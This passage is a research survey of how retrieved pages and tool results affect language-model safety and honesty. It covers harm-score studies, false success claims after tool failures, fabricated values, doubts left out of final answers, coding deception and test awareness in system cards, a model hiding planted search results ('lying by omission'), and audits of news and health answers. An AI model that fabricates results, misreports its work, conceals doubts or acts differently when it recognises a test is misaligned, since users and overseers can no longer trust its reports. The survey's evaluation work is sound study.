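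Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the agents were also told to search and summarise, while the plain models weren't. They themselves suggest that such instructions might compete with safety training. Another paper called *SafeSearch*, by Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, reports a similar pattern, with search agents producing harmful outputs more often than the models they were built on.

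### Fetched by a tool, pasted in or fetched earlier

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, 2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of how it reaches the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and saved each page so that every model would see the same content. Each page has a rating from 1 (opposes the harm) to 5 (directly enables it).

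Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model received | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page, fetched by a tool | 1.72 |
| Page that opposes the harm, fetched by a tool | 2.25 |
| Relevant page, fetched by a tool one turn before the request | 2.44 |
| Relevant page, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
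| Relevant page, fetched by a tool in response to the request | 2.66 |
| Page that directly enables the harm, fetched by a tool | 2.91 |

Fetching a relevant page raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.66 and the share of answers scoring at least 3 from 28.7% to 47.1%. Pasting the page into the prompt instead produced most of the same rise. The tool call added another 0.19 points on average, but only five of the eight models scored higher with the tool than with the pasted page. Formatting the pasted text as a tool result generally didn't close the gap.

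The score fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in a harmless turn before receiving the harmful request. Seven of the eight models did better in this order. Nawal and colleagues call the difference "commitment bias", because a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page seems less likely to refuse it.

An extra turn alone didn't explain the whole drop in the score. Adding a harmless turn without moving the fetch produced only about 35% of the reduction. Moving the fetch back into the same turn as the harmful request raised the score again, even with the same number of turns. This is good evidence that the timing of the fetch matters, though it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

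The off-topic result qualifies Yu and colleagues' conclusion. An unrelated page left the score close to its level without a page, so the mere presence of retrieved text can't be the whole cause. The two results are compatible if the single document in the Wikipedia test was on topic, which it probably was, since it came from a search about the user's request. But the low score for off-topic pages doesn't necessarily show better judgment, because the model had to answer from the page and an unrelated page may have given it nothing to answer with.

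### Why would a page against the harm make things worse?

Pages that opposed the harm raised the score from 1.80 to 2.25. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. In one case, a page of emergency advice for fire wardens changed a model's response to a request for a threat from refusal to full compliance, although the page contained no threats.

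Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on a dangerous subject activates what the model already knows about it. The harmful details in these answers were often missing from the page. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject but kept the page's opposition to the harm, the models refused again. If this explanation is right, the model isn't passing on harmful text from the tool, and checking the page for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

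The researchers sum up the separate effects in one formula:

$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma \tilde{s}, \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{s-1}{4}$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the rise in the harm score compared with giving the model no page. $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request and 0 if earlier. $s$ is the page's rating from 1 to 5. The effect of timing, $\beta$, is 0.22. The effect of what the page advocates, $\gamma$, is 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. If timing matters equally for all pages, the effect of relevance alone, $\alpha$, is 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23.

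For a page that directly enables the harm, these add up to 1.11 points, of which about 60% comes from what the page advocates. In the formula, this effect grows steadily with the rating, but the scores jump from 2.25 to 2.73 between ratings 1 and 2, then stay almost level until they reach 2.91 at rating 5. A page that opposes the harm only mildly may therefore be about as risky as a neutral one. The pages also differ in length and authority, among other things, so the rating may not explain the whole difference.

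The effects were much smaller in most of the six commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused most of the requests with or without such a page. They raised it by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse when it fetched the page a turn earlier, the reverse of the pattern in the other five.

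*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gives another reason for caution about opposing pages. It found that models gave unsafe answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer, and least often when the documents were irrelevant. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, some models gave more unsafe answers than they did without retrieval, while others gave about as many or fewer.

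*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that tool use also made models that work with images more likely to answer harmful requests, and it offers two possible reasons. Accumulating tool results may obscure the harmful intent of the original request, or the model may focus on describing what its tools found and neglect safety. In the text-only tests, the irrelevant documents made the input longer without making answers less safe. This is evidence against the first explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for long tasks with many tool calls.

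In the main tests by Nawal and colleagues, the request named the page to open. An agent that refused before searching would never get as far as opening a page, so the researchers also gave 11 models only the harmful request and a search tool. Ten of them ran a search on at least 5% of the requests, and six did so on at least 26.7%. This shows that agents sometimes search before they refuse, though not how harmful their answers would have been.

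### Quoting harmful text and endorsing it

Most of these tests count harmful text in an answer as a failure, but repeating it is sometimes right. A moderator who asks an assistant to review a reported post needs to know what the post says. A shop owner needs to hear about a customer's threat against an employee, perhaps in the customer's own words.

The objection applies most directly to the 90.71% figure from Ye and colleagues, which combines faithful copies of files that users had asked for with cases in which nobody had asked for the harmful text. Text introduced with "the file contains the following" is a quotation, but a tip about murder included among three random sentences is presented as the model's own work.

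The tests by Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring whether a model endorses harmful text. The users in these tests want an answer to an everyday question rather than a report on a web page, and the checklist covers a specific bad outcome. An agent that answers with dangerous advice has adopted the page's content, whether or not it names the source.

Attribution doesn't make every text safe to repeat, however. An insult does less damage when the answer makes clear who wrote it and why it is there. Working instructions for a weapon are just as usable inside quotation marks. A fair test would therefore combine different kinds of text with different requests, and the right response would depend on both:

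| What the user wants | Abuse, threats or false claims | Working instructions for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated, such as a sales total | Leave the text out, and mention it if the user should know | Leave the text out and say that it is there |
| To know what a page says | Quote or summarise it as the page's words | Describe the subject without the usable details |
| To moderate a post | Quote as much as the review needs | Name the kind of harm and point to the post |
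| Advice on the same subject | Answer from better sources | Refuse |

People could reasonably disagree about some of these entries, and developers have their own rules for content from tools. But test designers need to state the expected response for each combination before they count failures. They also need to include harmless texts, because otherwise a model that withholds everything would get a perfect score. ChatGLM-3-6B scored best in the early test partly because stopping counted as safe.

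The scoring should also record where the harmful details came from. If they were in the tool result, the model mishandled that result, but if the model added them after reading a page that opposed the harm, it mishandled the user's request. The final answer could look identical in both cases, and a single unsafe rate combines them.

Llama Guard 3, one of the safety filters that Nawal and colleagues tested, judged each request together with the page, and its decisions depended heavily on the request. It blocked 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when the same pages came with a neutral request for a summary. It blocked none of 488 harmless pairs.

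The researchers see the lower figure as a weakness because risky pages get through when the request looks innocent. That criticism is fair for pages that give usable instructions. But many of the pages warn against the harm, and a user who wants a summary of a safety warning should get one. Judging whether 35.0% is too low or too high would require separate rates for pages that warn and pages that instruct.

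## What do models tell users about failed or doubtful results?

Models usually report a failure when the tool's output states it explicitly and the user does not pressure them. They are less reliable when the user demands an answer or when an unusable result is labeled a success. When they question a result but still repeat it, they almost never warn the user.

A model may claim success after a tool has failed, repeat a result it doubts without saying so, or leave out or change part of what the tool returned. Researchers have measured false claims of success and unspoken doubts in thousands of answers, but they have much less evidence about omissions.

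### Claiming success after a visible failure

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested what models report when they can see that a tool has failed. (This is a different team from the one behind ToolMaze.) They wrote 100 tasks in which a web page doesn't load, an attachment is missing, a program crashes, a system denies access or the data are out of date. Each task has five parts:

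$$s = (u, o, e, r, h)$$

The model sees only the user's request $u$ and the failed result $o$. The people who judge its answer also see the evidence $e$ needed to claim success, a possible way $r$ to recover, and the help $h$ that the model can still give. Suppose a user asks whether a program passes its tests, and the software that runs the tests crashes. Here $e$ is a completed test run. The model doesn't have one, so "the tests pass" is unsupported even if the tests would have passed.

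The failure is fixed in advance, so every model gets the same evidence, and skill at choosing or retrying tools doesn't affect the score.

Six models answered each task twice under each of three policies, and people labelled all 3,600 responses. The baseline policy asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The transparency instruction also prohibited unsupported claims of access, verification or completion, and asked the model to state the limitation and offer a next step. The evidence contract required four separate fields. For the crashed test run, a reply under the contract could look like this:

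| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Status | Not completed |
| Evidence | The test software crashed before it produced any results |
| Limitation | I can't say whether the program passes |
| Next action | Restart the test software, or send me the log of the crash |

The researchers counted cases of false success (an unsupported claim that an action, check or task worked) and fabricated detail (specific content, such as a number or quotation, that the model had no evidence for). They also recorded whether each response was useful, since a model could avoid both errors by refusing everything.

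| Outcome | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success, all six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Fabricated detail, all six models | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
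| Useful response, all six models | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Useful answers became more common under the contract, rising by 23.9 points. False success fell by about 22 points, and much of the gain in usefulness may come from that drop, because an answer that falsely reports a passed test is hardly useful.

The baseline rate depends heavily on how the user asks. A fifth of the prompts were neutral. The others told the model what answer the user expected, stressed urgency, forced a choice or pressed the model to conceal the failure. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), the baseline false-success rate was 85.0% for forced choices and near zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer prompts. The average over all five kinds was 28.5%, which gives a rough value $x$ for the concealment prompts:

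$$\frac{85.0 + x + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} = 28.5, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 57.5$$

The true value is slightly lower if the three near-zero rates weren't exactly zero. These models would have looked almost perfect on a test with only neutral prompts and terrible on one with only forced choices. The 22.8% isn't an estimate of how often models lie about failures in everyday use. The tasks also varied with the kind of prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

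The contract changes the wording, the rules and the layout of the answer at once, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The layout could also have revealed the policy to the people judging the responses. Zhu and colleagues report no second round of labelling to check the first.

### Failures that look like successes

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, every failure is visible to the model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) compares failures that the tool reports with failures that it reports as successes. The questions are about invented company records, such as the balance of a bank account, so the answers can't come from training. The software forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool, which returned the same unusable result on every try.

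Suppose the tool reports the status "ok" but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". The researchers distinguish four kinds of answer:

- an honest report, which explains that the account service returned an unreadable value
- an unfaithful refusal, which withholds the balance for a false reason ("I am not able to access account balances")
- a hedged answer, which gives "#Zx!!" but warns that it may be corrupted
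- a fabrication, which gives an invented balance or "#Zx!!" itself without a warning

The paper calls fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest, although the test doesn't show any intent to deceive. The table gives the share of answers that were dishonest when the model had instructions to base its answer on the tool's value. Each kind of failure has 86 cases.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
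|---|---|
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", placeholder marking the value as redacted | 45.3% |
| All failures | 14.1% |

User pressure probably explains why Zhu and colleagues found a rate of 22.8% after visible failures while Sethi and colleagues found zeros. Sethi and colleagues put no pressure on the model, and Zhu and colleagues also found rates near zero for neutral prompts in their first three models. Together, the two experiments suggest that models usually report an announced failure honestly unless the user pushes for something else.

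The highest dishonest rate in the table probably overstates the harm, because it combines fabrications that users can spot with ones that look real. An answer that gives the balance as "redacted" counts as a fabrication, but the account's owner can see that it contains no number. An invented balance of 4,182.30 dollars is much worse, because nothing about it looks wrong.

Developers often don't tell a model what to do in such cases. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. The prompt from one of them, CrewAI, produced dishonest answers in 24.67% of cases under a slightly different procedure.

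The researchers then required the model to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer. This cut the dishonest share from 14.10% to 0.87%. With two instructions that asked the model to check the tool result but not to write a status line, the share was 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. This may also explain why the evidence contract worked better than the transparency instruction. But the status-line instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including redacted and empty results, and that list could explain some of the improvement.

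Neither experiment included cases in which the tool worked, so they can't show how often a contract or a status line would make a model report a failure that never happened. That rate matters because most tool calls succeed. If a tool works 99 times in 100, false alarms on 1% of the good results would be about as common as real failures.

The evidence from Sethi and colleagues is also narrower than the number of questions suggests. Most of it comes from one model. A larger model from the same family judged the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30 judgments. However, three other models showed the same changes when the researchers varied the instructions.

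### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

When a tool's error is silent, the model sees no failure to report, but it may still doubt the result. Yang and colleagues looked for such doubts in runs where agents had adopted a wrong search result or a wrong number from the code executor. They had a language model read the reasoning attached to each final answer and record whether the agent questioned a tool result and whether it mentioned the right answer. They separately checked whether the agent warned the user in its final answer.

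The table covers plausible search errors and the milder code errors. It omits the code results for the two Gemini models, which had readable reasoning in only three and five runs.

| Tool | Model | Runs | Questioned a result | Mentioned the right answer | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Qwen3-30B | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Search | Qwen3-235B | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
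| Search | GPT-5.4 nano | 445 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Search | GPT-5.4 mini | 418 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Search | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43 | 62.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Search | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 116 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Code | Qwen3-30B | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Code | Qwen3-235B | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Code | GPT-5.4 nano | 499 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Code | GPT-5.4 mini | 368 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

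The clearest case is Qwen3-30B with the code executor. The correct number appeared in its reasoning in 259 of the 355 runs, but all of those runs ended with the wrong number and no warning.

These percentages exclude runs in which the agent rejected the wrong result, so they don't show how often models notice errors in general. They also depend on how much reasoning a developer reveals. Qwen provides full traces, while GPT and Gemini provide summaries at most, and often nothing. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning may have included doubts that its summaries left out, so its low rates don't prove that it noticed errors less often.

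"Questioned a result" also covers a lot, from remarks about rounding and formatting to doubts about the value. When three people labelled a sample of the Qwen search traces, the automatic labels matched their majority view in 87.8% of cases. In most of the other cases, the automatic labels marked a conflict that the people didn't see. The share of reasoning that mentions the right answer is therefore stronger evidence, although a model can mention an answer without believing it.

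Warnings were rare among the other models as well. Across all 14 models and every kind of search and code error, agents that adopted a wrong value warned the user in 1,085 of 25,659 final answers, or 4.2%. Two-thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted a wrong value. Without this model, the rate was 1.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash warned the user in about one run in ten, and no other model did so in more than 7% of runs with either tool.

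A model can adopt a false result and still disclose reasons to doubt it. Muse Glimmer adopted plausible search errors at an almost exactly average rate, but its answers often gave users a reason to check them. It didn't do the same with numbers, and gave no warnings in the 37 code answers that the researchers could assess.

Sethi and colleagues found even fewer caveats. Of 5,111 responses, only one gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash either reported the failure or gave the value as if nothing were wrong.

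It is unclear why doubts in a model's reasoning are missing from its answer. A model might notice a conflict and then decide that the tool is probably right. The code task also required a final answer rounded to three decimal places, which may have made a caveat seem out of place. Whatever the reason, the omission can harm users, because they can't see the doubt or judge whether the model was right to dismiss it.

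### One doubtful total, three answers

Suppose the shop's owner wants to order stock in proportion to sales. The sales tool returns 84,200 dollars for September, but the model can see a list of orders that adds up to 48,200. The tool may be wrong, or the extra 36,000 dollars could be a wholesale deal that staff recorded somewhere else, and the model can't tell which.

| Response | What the owner reads | If the tool is wrong | If the tool is right |
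|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repetition | "September revenue was 84,200 dollars." | Orders too much stock and leaves the tool broken | Orders the right amount |
| Silent correction | "September revenue was 48,200 dollars." | Orders the right amount but leaves the tool broken | Orders too little and doesn't know why |
| Disclosure | "The sales tool gives 84,200 dollars, but the orders I can see add up to 48,200. Were there any sales outside this list?" | Uses the lower figure and has the tool repaired | Remembers the wholesale deal and uses the higher figure |

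Most tests give full credit to a model that corrects a tool's error without telling the user, because the researchers planted the error and know that the tool is wrong. In ordinary use, neither the user nor the model knows that. Users can apply information the model lacks only if the model tells them about the doubtful result.

An adoption rate can't show this advantage. In their search test, Yang and colleagues gave a separate label to answers that presented both values without choosing one, but counted them as "not adopted", the same as silent corrections.

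The owner has to read a warning and perhaps look something up, which is worth the trouble when 36,000 dollars are at stake. If the totals differed by only ten dollars, a warning would usually just distract from the answer.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers test some of this behaviour themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test called Broken Search Tool, which gives the model a task that would normally require a search. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

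A second test, Coding Deception, covers cases where a model falsely reports that it completed an action, had access to a tool, ran a check or is still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of false reports was four times Astra's. Later in September, OpenAI used slightly updated versions of both tests to add results for two more models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol and misreported coding work nearly eight times as often.

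These ratios show a large improvement between generations, but not how often users encounter the problem. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest answers, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to prevent such answers. In a more realistic simulation, based on about 50,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, minor flags for misbehaviour fell from 19.67% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.80% with GPT-6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most.

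*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary on Astra's system card, argues that good scores on OpenAI's tests don't establish that Astra is well aligned, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show that Astra recognised the broken search tool as a test. The commentary includes no reruns of OpenAI's experiments.

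Most outside evaluations on record test something other than whether models tell users about failed or doubtful results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations of alignment and monitorability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. A model could do well on all of these and still not tell the user that a search had failed.

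*Failure-Transparent Agents* comes closer to an independent check of the developers' claims, because outside researchers tested how GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 report failures. Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 had the highest baseline false-success rate of the six models tested. These findings don't contradict each other, because Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor on different tests, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared it with other companies' models and used prompts that put pressure on it.

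Anthropic has also tested what models do when they lack a tool or an attachment. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models frequently invented both the tool call and the result, as if they had queried a database. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 84.8% of prompts that called for a missing capability, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so newer models haven't always been more honest about missing tools. Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

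The best-known case of omission appears in a blog post titled *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). Anthropic gave the model a search tool, told it that the user wouldn't see the results, and planted false results about Anthropic. In some instances the model left this information out of its answer, which the post calls "lying by omission". Anthropic described this as the most concerning example of deception-related behaviour that it observed during the model's training.

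The planted stories were false, so repeating them as fact would have been wrong too. The model could have told the user that it had found a report about Anthropic and explained why it doubted the report. The experiment doesn't show how often models hide results in ordinary searches, and the model might be particularly biased on this subject. But it exposes a gap in tests that plant false results and count only how often models accept them, because a model that hides an unwelcome result would get the same score as one that openly rejects it.

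## What has been seen in deployed assistants?

Assistants that search the open web get a sizeable share of news and health answers wrong. In 2025, journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers to ordinary news questions. When auditors asked about false claims that were already circulating, chatbots repeated them in 20% to 35% of answers. These figures come from finished products such as ChatGPT and Google's search summaries, so they reflect real use better than experiments with planted errors do. But they are harder to interpret, because an auditor sees the question, the answer and perhaps some links, but not the text that the search tool returned.

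### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches by the public. The broadcasters asked them in 14 languages in May and June 2025, each time telling the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. They also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants off their sites.

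The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim. Accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

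This was the second round of the research, after a first that the BBC ran alone in December 2024. In a rough comparison of the BBC journalists' results from the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which would make the improvement look larger. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

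The judges had a stake in the result, because assistants compete with broadcasters for readers and one participating broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. To limit bias, the organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, and project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem.

### False claims that are already circulating

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims. According to Euronews (2025), its staff write three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers per round.

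NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that 35% of answers repeated a false claim, up from 18% a year earlier. The table adds three other rounds, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Some of the debunking rates are calculated from the other two columns.

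| Round | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28% | – | – |

The chatbots' error rate doubled between the two audits, but the headline omits that they also debunked false claims more often, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the share that repeated a false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also given the chatbots web access between the audits. Because both changes happened in the same period, the figures can't show how much of the rise came from search.

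The rate also jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. The chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so the choice of claims probably matters a lot. Rankings of individual products are even less certain. The Decoder reports August rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, or three and five answers out of 30. In May 2026, NewsGuard tested the same 11 products as in January, and it offers the results as a download.

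*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, compared chatbots with ordinary search and used no malicious prompts. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

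NPR also examined the summaries that search engines place above their links. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their rates are based on different sets of questions.

The chatbots left false stories wholly unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search links did, and the summaries did so more often than the links. But the standard for links was lenient. A page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, even though a user might click a false link and never open the accurate one below it.

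Google disputed some of this, telling NPR that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed, Meta described safeguards in its training, and OpenAI cited its published rules on using reliable evidence.

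Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. Removing those summaries prevents the same errors, but it doesn't show that Bing would handle a new false story any better.

### Health answers in Google's summaries

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include and which claims it should avoid. GPT-4.1 marked the summaries against these lists. In a separate check, it agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with each other.

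For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors' list named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those summaries contained such a claim. This rate doesn't apply to the remaining questions, where the doctors hadn't anticipated a particular error. The summaries did better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. Of the points the summaries lost for accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors.

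The researchers then used a program, HallOumi, to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. It classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. Human readers found support more often, and after correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate the share at 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

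An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the citations supported a summary and how accurate it was. Summaries without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Gemini may have answered largely from its own knowledge, or it may have written the answer first and then looked for matching pages. The pages could also have been out of date. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare the summaries with Gemini's answers to the same questions without search.

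Support rates also vary between audits. HallOumi found support for 67% of statements in an earlier evaluation featured in the New York Times. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, and about one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources, as NPR reported. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the rate of unsupported claims was higher in their audit partly because the health questions were harder. Google responded to the one-in-nine figure by telling NPR that its summaries sometimes combine several pages and draw on related searches that the user didn't request.

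### Three causes of a wrong answer

Sometimes the source is fake. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its reporting. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

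Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned media more often than its successful answers did, so false sources may also have affected Claude. This correlation doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, because the stories Claude got wrong may have had few reliable sources.

In other cases the source is accurate but the assistant misreports it. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking, not as a tax on such goods.

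BBC/EBU provides counts for this cause. Whenever journalists found a significant inaccuracy, they recorded whether the assistant had cited their broadcaster's content but reproduced it incorrectly.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant inaccuracy | Misreproduced the broadcaster's cited content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 135 | 61 | 45% |
| Copilot | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Gemini | 94 | 67 | 71% |
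| Perplexity | 111 | 83 | 75% |
| All four | 464 | 288 | 62% |

The journalists didn't include misreported content from other outlets, so the true share could be higher. But a citation doesn't prove that the assistant had read the page. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. In some of the 288 cases, the assistant may therefore have made up the content and attributed it to a broadcaster.

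A source that was accurate when published, or that was written as satire, can also lead to a false answer if an assistant treats it as current fact. Copilot used a 2006 article to tell the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment, including a lewd joke, as evidence. Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla. BBC/EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, but gives no separate rates for old pages or satire.

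Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, went further in sorting errors by cause. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. The models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, with accuracy ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

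Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors. They attributed 38.8% to searches that found too little relevant material and 32.7% to relevant sources with different details. Misread sources, facts attached to the wrong person or place, and dropped qualifiers together made up only 9.3%. Outdated information and confused dates accounted for 1.8%, although the researchers think this is an undercount.

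The large difference between this result and the 62% from BBC/EBU doesn't show that assistants have mostly stopped misreporting their sources. The tests required different kinds of answers. A multiple-choice question needs one fact, whereas a written answer contains many statements and quotations that can be wrong. The BBC/EBU audit also tested older assistants.

Suzgun and colleagues can't isolate false sources either, because they treated the BBC's figure as the right answer. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. A model that chose 10% had followed a source that disagreed with the BBC, but that source wasn't necessarily false.

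| Audit | False source | True source misreported | Satire or old page taken as current fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | Examples only | Counts for the broadcasters' own content | Examples only |
| NewsGuard's regular audits | Can't separate | Can't separate | Can't separate |
| NPR | Checks links against lists of state-aligned media | Can't separate | Can't separate |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Mixed with other differences between sources | Counts | Counts date errors, but not satire |
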